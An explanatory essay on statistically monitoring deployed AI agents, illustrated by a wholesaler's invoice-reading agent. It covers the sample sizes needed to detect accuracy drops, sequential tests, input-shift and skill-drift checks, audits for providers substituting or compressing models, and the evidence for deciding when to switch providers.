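The wholesaler raises an alarm if the scores differ by more than 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance only 5% of the time when nothing has changed. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of an alarm if the fall is real. For that, the true fall has to exceed the alarm level by another 0.84 standard errors, so it must equal 2.8 standard errors in total. Solving for n gives

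n = 2.8² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 95% to 92%, this is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,050 invoices in each month. At three minutes per invoice, clerks would need more than 50 hours a month to write down the correct values.

A fall from 95% to 92% doesn't have to mean that the agent has become slightly worse at everything. If a faulty variant handles a tenth of the traffic and is 30 points less accurate, the average is

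0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 65% = 92%

The number of cases needed rises steeply as the affected share shrinks. The next table uses some of the shares from the incidents above and an assumed drop of 30 points on affected requests, since neither company published the real difference.

| Share of requests affected | Fall in average accuracy | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (Sonnet 4, early August 2025) | 0.24 points | 132,000 |
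| 3% (ChatGPT, August 2026) | 0.9 points | 10,000 |
| 10% | 3 points | 1,050 |
| 16% (Sonnet 4, worst hour) | 4.8 points | 460 |
| 100% | 30 points | 24 |

On these assumptions, no probe set of ordinary size would have caught the Sonnet 4 bug in its first three weeks. A few hundred probes would have caught it if they had been sent during the worst hour.

The last row suggests that anyone who knows which server handled each request can test with far fewer cases. If they group the results by server, about 24 cases from a faulty server and 24 from a healthy one should reveal a 30-point gap, although the formula is only rough for such small samples. The provider can do this easily, as OpenAI did when it ran evaluations on each type of hardware. A customer usually can't see which server replied, and sticky routing may send all of that customer's probes to a healthy server while other customers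 keep getting the faulty one. The wholesaler should at least send its probes at different times and in separate sessions.

Using the same invoices every time also reduces the number needed because, as in a comparison of two agents, only the invoices with different results matter. If the agent gives consistent answers and the change breaks 3% of invoices without fixing any, about 265 invoices are enough. If 5% of invoices go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, the test needs about 600. Someone also has to write down the correct values only once.

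But a reused probe set becomes less useful over time. It never includes new kinds of invoice, and a seller who learns which invoices are in it can tune the agent to them. The wholesaler should therefore also score some fresh invoices, even if there are only enough to detect a large fall in performance.

A provider can avoid some of these problems with a control group. If it randomly splits live traffic between the new version and the old one, both get the same mix of inputs and users at the same time, so changes in inputs or expectations can't explain a difference between them. The provider still needs just as many cases to detect a drop, which may be why a small canary group did not reveal Anthropic's bugs.

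### Checking every day

The 1,050-case calculation assumes one comparison, on a date chosen beforehand. Somebody who wants to catch a fall quickly will test every day, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 30 independent daily tests that each have a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Staff who keep investigating false alarms will soon ignore the alarms.

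One solution is to divide the 5% among the checks. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) does this for an agent that repeatedly proposes changes to itself, each of which has to pass a test on fresh cases. The j-th test gets a share of the allowed error rate proportional to 1/j². The shares add up to no more than 5%, so the overall error rate stays within that limit however many tests follow. If the wholesaler used the whole 5% for a single measure this way, the first check would get 3% and the tenth only 0.03%. Later checks would need more cases to detect the same fall.

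A running test avoids fixed checks altogether. It keeps a number M, which starts at 1, and updates it after each invoice. The multiplier is the probability of the result if accuracy has fallen to 92%, divided by its probability if accuracy is still 95%:

- after a correct invoice, 0.92 / 0.95 ≈ 0.97
- after a faulty invoice, 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6

As long as accuracy stays at 95%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.92 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.08 / 0.05) = 1. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then implies that M has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The wholesaler can therefore check M after every invoice and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

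If accuracy is 92% from the start, M takes roughly 400 invoices on average to reach 20, though individual runs vary widely. If accuracy is 65%, M takes just over 20 invoices. The test therefore detects a large drop much sooner than a small one, and nobody has to guess the size of the drop beforehand.

The guarantee holds only if the invoices are independent random draws and the starting accuracy is really 95%. Sending the same 200 invoices every day breaks the first condition. If accuracy was 94% all along, the average multiplier is slightly above 1 and the 5% limit no longer holds. A long good period also delays detection. After 1,000 invoices at 95%, M will typically be about 0.001, and it will then take more than 800 invoices at 92% to bring M back to 1. The wholesaler can limit this delay by restarting the test every month, if it accepts an average of up to one false alarm every 20 months.

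### Monitoring without known answers

All of these tests need correct answers, which are often the scarcest part. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) lists missing answers among the main barriers to monitoring. The report draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Practitioners said that monitoring lacks trusted standards. They asked whether anyone had measured performance at the start, which is necessary for measuring a fall, and how far performance should drop before somebody acts. They also had no agreed answer to how often to check, and one participant asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous.

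User feedback isn't enough to detect falling performance. Participants in the workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. The report also describes a conflict between monitoring and privacy, which also slowed Anthropic's investigation in 2025. Rao and colleagues collected both opinions and published claims but didn't test any monitoring method, so their report shows which problems practitioners recognise but not how common or serious each one is.

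Monitoring inputs takes much less work than testing accuracy, because nobody has to label the correct answers. Suppose the share of invoices that are scans rises from two in seven to one in two, which lowers the invoice agent's accuracy from 95% to 92%. By the same formula as before, about 78 invoices from each period are enough to detect the new mix. The wholesaler receives more than 300 a day, so it could detect the change by the next morning. A test of accuracy would need 1,050 labelled invoices to detect the resulting fall in accuracy.

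But a change in inputs doesn't establish that accuracy has fallen. Software that monitors only inputs and outputs can measure what share of invoices are of each kind, but not how accurately the agent handles each kind. Suppose an invoice is dated 03/04/2026 and the agent records 3 April. This is right if the supplier is British and wrong if the supplier is American and meant 4 March. If the page gives no other clue, the input and output are identical in both cases, so analyzing them can't reveal whether the agent was right. If a British supplier's invoices start coming from its American office in the same format, accuracy on those dates can fall from 100% to nearly zero without any change in what the software measures.

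The opposite error is also possible. If the share of scans falls, an input monitor will report a shift, although accuracy has probably improved.

Checks that don't use known correct answers can still prove that some results are wrong. If the line items on 200 of 10,000 entries don't add up to the total, and the original invoices did add up, then at least 200 entries are wrong and accuracy is at most 98%. If a second agent reads the same invoices and disagrees with the first on 6% of them, at least one agent is wrong each time, so the less accurate one has an error rate of at least 3%. Neither check can show that the remaining entries are right, because an entry with a wrong date can still add up and two agents can make the same mistake.

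For these reasons, Lonkar argues that a shift alarm should trigger a reassessment and shouldn't count as evidence about whether the earlier test results still hold. The detector can raise false alarms or miss subtle changes, so the organisation should write down its thresholds and response beforehand. After a serious shift, it might stop accepting automatic updates, collect a new representative sample, or have people review more of the work. Lonkar offers this as guidance and tested the underlying statistical method only in simulations, but the reasoning is sound. If the wholesaler's share of scans jumps, somebody should score a few hundred recent invoices that week.

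### When tools and facts change

Some faults come from outside both the agent and its inputs. Many agents rely on written instructions, called skills, for recurring jobs such as setting up a web service. A skill may name a software version, a web address or a setting that later changes. The skill is then out of date, even though neither it nor the model has changed.

In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined 49 real skills for software work and confirmed that 22 contained something out of date. A task may not use the outdated part, so this high share is not a failure rate. All 49 skills came from a single benchmark, and the share could be quite different in other fields.

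The simplest monitor checks every address and version number in a skill and reports any that have changed. In Fan and colleagues' tests, this produced false alarms in 40% of cases where nothing important had changed. A changed version number may stop the job from working if it is in an installation command, but is harmless in a comment. Their tool, SkillGuard, therefore uses a language model to decide which details the skill depends on, and checks only those. It raised no false alarms in 599 control cases, 250 of which contained real but harmless changes.

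SkillGuard also missed a lot. When the researchers told it what had changed in the outside world, it found 76% of the outdated details with the best language model and 24% with the weakest. In the scan of the 49 real skills, it had to find the changes itself. It flagged 14 skills, including 12 of the 22 known to be out of date, and missed the other ten. The researchers later decided that the other two flagged skills were also out of date, which would mean it caught 14 out of 24.

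An alarm from SkillGuard is therefore worth acting on, but the lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that a skill still works. Fan and colleagues say that SkillGuard can't replace running a skill, since some assumptions are visible only when the skill runs. When SkillGuard finds a fault, it also identifies the outdated detail. A language model repaired 78% of skills in one attempt when given that detail, and 10% when told only that the skill was out of date.

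The wholesaler could do the same for its own agent by listing the outside facts the agent depends on, such as the supplier list, tax rates and the field names in the accounting software, and checking each of them every week. Whenever a fact changes, the wholesaler should also update the answers in its probe set. Otherwise, correct answers from an agent that has learned the new fact will be scored as wrong.

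### Planted faults

The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI show that users can notice a problem before the provider's tests detect it. They don't show how often monitoring works, because companies rarely publish reports on faults they catch before anyone complains. Users also sometimes complain when there is no fault, and nobody has counted those complaints either.

A provider could test its monitoring fairly by having one team introduce faults of known size into a copy of its live service, on dates the monitoring team doesn't know, with some periods free of faults. The provider would then publish how long each fault went unnoticed, how many bad answers the service gave in that time, and how many false alarms the monitoring team raised. The trial could include Anthropic's six documented problems, but it should also include new faults because Anthropic's engineers now know what to look for.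 It should cover both faults that affect all traffic slightly and faults that affect a small share badly. If the monitors usually caught a fault like the one that affected a tenth of traffic within a few days, with only a few false alarms a year, a buyer could reasonably rely on them for errors that people can correct later. For payments to the wrong account, even a one-day delay may be too long, and the wholesaler would still need a rule that blocks such payments.

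The wholesaler can run a small version itself. During a week when payments from 30 correct entries are on hold, someone outside the accounts team changes one value in each entry and counts how many of the errors the clerks and automatic checks catch. If they catch 12, the office detects roughly 40% of such errors, with a 95% interval from about 25% to 58%. If the office finds 200 faulty invoices in a month, there were then probably about 500 in total, the number to expect from an agent that is still 95% accurate.

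## Is the model being served the one that was tested?

Suppose the invoice agent scored 95% with one model, and the company hosting that model later replaces it with a compressed copy or a cheaper model under the same name. The 95% was then measured on a system the wholesaler no longer has. Serving a different or altered model under the promised model's name is called model substitution, and it can be deliberate or accidental.

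The risk is greatest with open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so any company can run them and sell access. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, releases its Kimi models this way.

### How one name comes to cover different systems

Many providers compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes cutting the model GLM 5.2 from 8 bits to 4, which shrank it from 705 GB to 421 GB. The 4-bit version produced 92 tokens a second for a single request, up from 60. Its benchmark scores fell by at most 0.8 points, and Cloudflare calls the two versions indistinguishable.

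Most of those benchmarks consist of short exam questions, which can miss faults that appear only with long documents. Cloudflare also uses 8 bits for the memory that holds the text another model, Kimi K2.6, has already processed. Engineers at vLLM, a project that makes free software for serving models, found that 8-bit calculations could produce serious errors once that text reached 100,000 tokens, and changed their software to address this.

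Settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, also affect a model's results. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong settings of this kind caused many of the odd benchmark scores users had reported for its K2 Thinking model.

Even with identical weights and settings, the serving software can change a model's answers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on five serving programs and a reference program, all on the same type of chip. The largest gap between programs was 16.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems where a small reasoning model scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama. Across all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median gap between the best and worst program was about 3.3 points.

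A model can also keep its name after unannounced updates to the files that accompany its weights, or during faults such as the server bugs that affected Claude in 2025.

### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Moonshot AI built a public test, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, after users complained that Kimi K2 was unreliable at tool calls. A tool call is a structured request from a model to other software, for example to enter an invoice in the accounts. The test sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service.

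One measure, trigger similarity, is about when the model calls a tool. Let TP be the number of requests on which both services call one, FP the number on which only the provider does, and FN the number on which only Moonshot does. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

trigger similarity = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Results from Moonshot's service don't fully match from one run to the next. Agreement between runs averaged 84% for the K2 0905 model, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%.

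The other measure, schema accuracy, is the share of tool calls that have the required format. A call that leaves out the invoice total would fail. These are some of the results for K2 0905 from November 2025:

| Service | Trigger similarity | Tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | at least 80% | 1,365 | 100% |
| vLLM software | at least 80% | 1,325 | 76% |
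| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84% |

A provider can pass one measure and fail the other. Groq's calls were all valid, but it made too many of them on requests where Moonshot didn't call a tool. Together called tools at about the right times but got the format wrong in 28% of calls. Judging by its figures, Nebius called a tool on only about 485 of the 1,274 requests where Moonshot did. An invoice agent with that fault would often reply in plain text instead of entering the invoice.

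Moonshot later extended the verifier to six checks. One tests whether the provider enforces the right settings. The other five cover reading text in images, other visual questions, long mathematical answers, tool calls and a full coding test. The long answers are meant to expose compression and memory faults that don't show up in short benchmarks. All six checks take about 15 hours in total on two servers with eight chips each.

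Moonshot competes with the providers it grades, and it grades them against its own service. But it has published half of the tool-call requests, and anyone can rerun them with EvalScope, a testing toolkit. A provider could tune its service to the published half.

### What caused one gap

In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer reports that K2 0905 made 218 valid tool calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The engineer traced the failures to the template that turns a conversation into the text the model reads, and to how vLLM handled that template and the model's replies.

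vLLM was discarding a setting that the template needed. The text therefore lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. vLLM also turned empty messages into a list, which the template printed as stray code in the middle of the text. Finally, vLLM threw away tool calls whose ID had a slightly unusual format. Moonshot's service rarely has this problem because it corrects old IDs before the model reads them.

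After fixes to the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000, but 318 were still invalid. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which limits the model to the tools offered. The service's perfect score therefore reflects both the model and the Enforcer, while a company that downloads the weights gets only the model.

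Four companies in Moonshot's test scored 72% to 73% on schema accuracy, close to the 73% and 76% scored by two free programs for serving models. A missing safeguard explains these similar scores better than four separate decisions to cheat.

### The providers' reply

Providers argue that such differences shouldn't count as fraud. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many providers, has checked the format of billions of tool calls. Clark (2025) says in *Provider Variance* that OpenRouter doesn't believe any of its providers has ever intentionally lowered quality. Providers' benchmark scores for one new model differed widely in the first week but were much closer by the following month, which is consistent with early technical problems. In *Auto Exacto*, Oliva (2026) attributes most of the variation to the software that reads tool calls, and reports no measurable effect from compression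 alone. OpenRouter depends on these providers for its business, but the vLLM case supports its explanation.

Some differences are also meant to help the customer. According to Fireworks' *The Benchmark Gap*, Moonshot treats certain settings for Kimi K2.5 as fixed, while Fireworks makes them the default and lets customers change them. Differences between providers can also be too small to detect. Wang (2026) compared Kimi K3 as served by Fireworks and by Moonshot on a web-design task and found no clear difference in quality.

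The reply is convincing about intent, at least for established providers, but it doesn't make an old test result valid. An agent whose tool calls fail a quarter of the time is no more useful if the cause is an honest mistake. Disclosure helps more, because buyers can then test the version they will use. Cloudflare, for example, says that it compresses GLM 5.2, so a buyer can test the compressed version.

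*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. It found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested eight models on each of three services. A fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to set questions with those of known models, pointed to a different model from the one advertised in 11 of the 24 cases. On two services, "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

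The same test raised false alarms 3% of the time on services the researchers had set up honestly, so chance would account for about one of the 11. But two of the 11 matched a larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, which cost-cutting is unlikely to explain. Zhang and colleagues treat a mismatch as evidence of substitution, not as proof of it or of an intent to deceive.

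### Testing identity from answers alone

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could usually name their family and developer but almost never gave their size or compression correctly. A provider can also instruct a model to give another name. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either, because even with randomness turned off, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models.

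An auditor therefore has to compare probabilities. Let P_spec(y | x) be the probability that the promised model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y | x) the probability for whatever model is really running. The two hypotheses are

H₀: P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x

H₁: P_actual(y | x) ≠ P_spec(y | x) for some prompts

The auditor rejects H₀ if the answers would be very unlikely under it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, do this for open-weight models, using a copy that the auditor runs:

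1. Send 100 ordinary prompts to the provider, once each.
2. Run each prompt 100 times on the auditor's copy.
3. Score every answer by how typical it is of the copy. At each point in the answer, the copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer actually used, so odd answers score high.
4. For each prompt, find where the provider's answer falls among the copy's 100 answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.
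5. Test whether the 100 resulting positions are spread evenly.

The position in step 4 is

r = (L + U × E) / m

where m is the number of answers from the copy, L is how many of them score lower than the provider's answer, E is how many tie with it, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the provider runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same source and is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. A different model's answers will tend to bunch up, often near the top.

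Step 5 uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest position. A perfectly even spread makes the sum zero, and an ω² above about 0.46 is significant at the 5% level. If the 100 answers were spread evenly over the top four-fifths of the range, ω² would be about 1.33, and the auditor would reject H₀.

The researchers mixed a substitute's answers with genuine ones in proportions from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rates. The averages were 39% to 64% for 4-bit copies of three models and 5% to 13% for 8-bit copies, hardly better than the 5% expected from false alarms. The test therefore misses most mild compression, though this may be the kind that matters least.

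The rank-based test was also tried on live services. An older method that compares text character by character flagged Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model every time, because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the older method flagged the service 21% of the time. The rank-based test flagged it 19% of the time without any correction.

### Allowing for honest differences

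Honest providers' setups can differ by more than a missing space. Providers choose different temperatures, add standing instructions or discourage repetition, and they rarely document these choices. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the broader null hypothesis that the promised model produced the answers under at least one legitimate configuration.

Their method also needs a copy of the model. It gives each answer a score

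z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is how surprising the t-th token is to the copy, Hₜ is how surprising a token at that point would be on average, and σₜ² is the variance. A score near zero is typical, and a score above 3 is very odd.

Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, while a substitute model produces some answers that look odd at any temperature. The method therefore finds the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm level, the researchers ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and chose a count that each exceeded at most 5% of the time. In one setting, the method raised an alarm if more than five of 200 answers scored above 3.

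Mei and colleagues tried this method on 26 live services that appeared to be honest. The highest false alarm rate was 6.9%, below their limit of 10%. They also replaced 10% of the genuine answers with answers from a substitute model, in 16 combinations of substitute and type of request. The method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 combinations with 200 requests, and at least 70% of the time in 14 combinations with 400. When they gave the rank-based test and another older method the same allowance for honest differences, neither detected 10% substitution at all in the main comparisons.

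The method detected one substitute no more than 7% of the time. This was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer and giving long answers.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and didn't require knowing the correct answers. Detecting the same model substitution from a drop in accuracy could take more than 1,000 labelled invoices a month.

These results call for caution because the researchers classified services as honest from the providers' own descriptions and a short test of the temperature setting, without inspecting any servers. The method also depends on what the auditor accepts as legitimate. When the researchers left out settings that discourage repetition, it flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time. Services that used 4-bit copies nearly always passed on short answers, so a buyer who objects to 4-bit compression can't rely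 on a pass.

### Providers who try to evade the test

A dishonest provider can send only some requests to the cheaper model. If a share p of the answers is genuine, the customer sees

P_mixed(y | x) = p × P_spec(y | x) + (1 − p) × P_alt(y | x)

where P_alt describes the substitute. As p approaches 1, the mixture becomes harder to tell from the real thing. Cai and colleagues found that an older test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a compressed copy. API-TAIL can detect smaller shares of many substitutes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method that can also estimate the share, provided the substitute is in its library of known models.

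A provider that recognises test requests could also serve the genuine model only for those requests, so well-known benchmark questions are poor probes. The wholesaler can make recognition harder by using ordinary invoices as test requests and mixing them into its normal traffic, but Zhu and colleagues haven't tried their test against a provider that knows how it works.

An agent's choice of tools may identify its model better than its wording does. *AgentProv* (2026) gives the claimed model and the suspect service the same tasks and tools, then compares how often they choose each tool. It told the models apart in all 630 pairs tested.

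Some providers also report the probability the model gave to each token. These probabilities are stronger evidence than text because they are very sensitive to changes in the weights. But four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 didn't report them, and hardware and software also cause small differences in the probabilities.

Hardware attestation lets a customer check which model is running without inferring it from the answers. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that the server's owner can't secretly alter. The chip computes and signs a hash of the software and weights, which the customer compares with the hash of the published model. If the customer's connection ends inside the sealed part, the provider can't divert some requests to a cheaper model without breaking the connection.

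Cai and colleagues measured how much the technology slows a small Llama model on one chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by about 3%, and the first token took 16% longer to arrive. The greater obstacle is that providers have to adopt the technology. Customers also need published hashes and serving software they can inspect, and they have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### What a matching identity leaves open

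Closed models such as GPT-5 have no public copy for an auditor to run, so Zhang and colleagues used the developer's official service as the reference. *KBF* (2026) describes a similar approach, with reference answers from one fixed provider for each of 16 commercial services. This can expose a reseller that serves a different model, but it can't show whether the developer has changed the model, because the reference would change too. To check for such a change, a buyer can save a large set of answers on the day of its accuracy test and compare later answers with them. A match applies only to the period of the comparison.

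A service can also pass an identity test and still perform badly. In the audit of shadow APIs, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google and about 37% through each of the three unofficial services. The fingerprint test identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three. Wrong settings, added instructions or an altered version of the model might explain the gap, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause.

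A substituted model can also score about the same as the one it replaces. One service offered a model as GPT-4o-mini that had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the researchers tested both models directly on a set of hard science questions, Qwen scored 42.9% and GPT-4o-mini 44.6%, so that benchmark would hardly have revealed the swap. The gap was wider on competition mathematics, where Qwen scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini 14.4%.

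Even perfect attestation proves only that the provider is running the promised weights and software. If the template has an error, the chip will still sign the hash of the faulty template. If the genuine model reads only 68% of handwritten invoices correctly, an exact copy will be no more accurate.

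## When is it safe to switch providers as inputs change?

When the invoice agent's accuracy falls from 95% to 86% because the share of handwritten invoices has grown from 10% to 40%, the wholesaler will probably start looking at other providers. But all its evidence is about the agent it already has. That evidence may justify taking work away from the agent, but it doesn't show that another agent would do better.

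Switching agents may not remove the cause of the problem. If the current agent relies on an outdated supplier list, its replacement will probably get the same list. If the new invoices are so faint that clerks struggle to read them, every agent may do badly. A fault on the provider's servers may end before the switch is finished.

### Two agents and a changing mix

Call the present agent A and its rival B. A reads 98% of typed invoices and 68% of handwritten ones correctly, while B reads 95% and 80%. Which agent is better depends on the mix:

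| Handwritten share | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | Faulty invoices avoided each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 93.5% | 150 by using A |
| 20% | 92% | 92% | none |
| 40% | 86% | 89% | 300 by using B |

If h is the handwritten share, A's accuracy in percent is 98 − 30h and B's is 95 − 15h. A is more accurate until h reaches 3/15, or 20%, and B is more accurate above that.

B looks like the right choice when 40% of invoices are handwritten, but a small trial would leave that in doubt. Suppose B's 80% accuracy on handwriting comes from reading 16 of 20 invoices correctly. The Wilson interval for that result runs from about 58% to 92%, and B needs at least 72.5% on handwriting to match A's overall accuracy. Switching could therefore prevent about 780 faulty invoices a month or add about 560. The crossover point is also uncertain. It could be as low as 11% handwriting, or there might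 be no crossover, because at 58% B would be worse than A on both kinds of invoice.

If B really reads 80% of handwritten invoices correctly, a larger test would settle this. If B read 112 of 140 correctly, the lower end of the interval would be 72.6%, just enough to beat A. This calculation treats the other three accuracy rates as exact, which they aren't, so the wholesaler should test both agents on the same new invoices.

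### Does the better agent stay better?

A buyer might hope to skip that test, on the grounds that whichever agent did better on the old invoices will also do better on the new ones. Image recognition offers good evidence for this. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on data that had changed in some way, such as satellite images from later years. Accuracy often fell, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Their results lay close to a line:

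Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

Here a and b are constants, and Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line explained 98.4% of the variation among 162 models on the satellite images, and 99.6% among 219 models on a newly collected version of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs.

If invoice agents followed a line like this with b equal to 1, B would fall from 93.5% to about 83% when A fell from 95% to 86%, and would still be behind. In the example, B instead gets 89% because it is unusually good at the kind of invoice that has become more common, which no one could have known from the old overall scores.

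Miller and colleagues also found a case where the line didn't hold, so a model's score on the old inputs didn't predict its score on the new ones. The models had to detect tumours in images of breast tissue, and the new images came from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models that scored 95% on images from the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new ones.

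Models that are more accurate on old data can even be less accurate on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, used the same tissue images and retrained the last layer of ten networks for different lengths of time. Among the versions of nearly every network, those that did better on images from the original hospitals tended to do worse on images from the new one. The pattern was clearer when they trained versions to rely on different features of the images. They also found inverse patterns, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed this by comparing models that were too similar, or by mixing networks and training lengths in ways that hid it.

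Their explanation is that a model can learn a clue that helps with the old data but misleads it on the new data. For example, an invoice agent might learn that the largest number on the page is the total. This works until suppliers start printing the customer's outstanding balance at the bottom, and then the agent that relied on the clue most will make the most errors. Wrong labels in the training data can make this worse. In experiments in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the relation between accuracy on the old data and accuracy on the new data was positive when few labels were wrong and negative when many were.

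It is harder to say how common reversals are. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) describes a set of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs on which better models do worse, but the researchers chose the photographs to produce that result. Even on those photographs, among models built on CLIP, which had learned from a much broader collection of images, the better ones still did better. All of these studies tested image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about commercial agents that read invoices.

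One partial check doesn't need correct answers. According to *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), when models' accuracies on old and new inputs lie close to a line, so do the rates at which pairs of models agree with each other. When the first relationship is weak, so is the second. Agreement is easy to measure, but fitting a line takes many models, and the wholesaler has two. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that other methods of estimating accuracy without correct answers fail when the mix of groups changes and the groups contain strong misleading clues, which is one of the situations where a buyer would most need such an estimate.

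A small change in the inputs is therefore unlikely to reverse a large gap between two agents. But A and B are only 1.5 points apart on the old mix, and the wholesaler knows that A does poorly on the growing group, so the old rankings are little help in choosing between them.

### Different providers, same mistakes

Agents from different providers may still fail on the same invoices. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a buyer who switched between them would almost always have received the same wrong answer on those questions. The researchers knew of no public link between the two.

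*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, though the answer key may have been wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) examined 67 newer models from 21 providers. In one comparison, all the models got the same 5.2% of questions wrong, whereas a statistical model that already allowed for related errors predicted 2.3%. On coding tasks the figure was 7.9%.

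Shared errors affect how much testing a switch needs. Suppose A and B both read the same 100 handwritten invoices, and A gets 68 right and B gets 80. That 12-point lead could come about in different ways:

| How the errors overlap | Invoices B fixes | Invoices B breaks | Chance of so large a gap if the agents were equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| B fails only where A fails | 12 | 0 | 0.05% |
| The errors are unrelated | about 26 | about 14 | 8% |

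If B fails only on invoices where A also fails, 100 invoices are plenty to show that B is better. If their errors are unrelated, the same lead is weaker evidence, and switching introduces 14 errors that A did not make. Some of these may be on invoices from suppliers whose paperwork has never caused trouble, which clerks have learned to approve with little checking.

Unrelated errors have an advantage too, because they make it worthwhile to keep both agents. Chen points out that a system which always picks one of its members' answers can't be more accurate than

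1 − β

where β is the share of cases that every member gets wrong. At 40% handwriting, this ceiling is 90.8% if A's and B's errors overlap as much as possible, and 97.4% if they are unrelated. The wholesaler can get 90.8% in either case by sending typed invoices to A and handwritten ones to B. That beats the 89% it would get from B alone, provided something can sort the invoices correctly.

This works because the type of invoice is a good predictor of which agent will be right. Chen found that without such a strong signal, combining models rarely did better than using the best single model.

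### Do the instructions carry over?

The wholesaler has probably spent months adjusting A's prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with each invoice. A prompt that suits one model may suit another less well. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, measured the loss as

Δ = (new model's score with the old model's prompt) − (new model's score with its own best prompt)

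On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 92.3% with a prompt carried over from the older GPT-4o and 98.4% with a prompt tuned for o3. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, o3 scored 77.9% with the GPT-4o prompt, slightly below GPT-4o's own score of 79.8%. A company that upgraded to o3 without changing its prompt could have concluded that the newer model was worse.

These losses overstate the harm done by moving a prompt. Wang and colleagues say that the GPT-4o prompt can also be seen as a default prompt, so part of the gap is the benefit of tuning. A better model can matter far more than a better prompt. On a set of competition problems, GPT-4o scored 5.5%, o3 scored 48.6% with the same prompt, and an adapted prompt raised o3's score to 56.4%.

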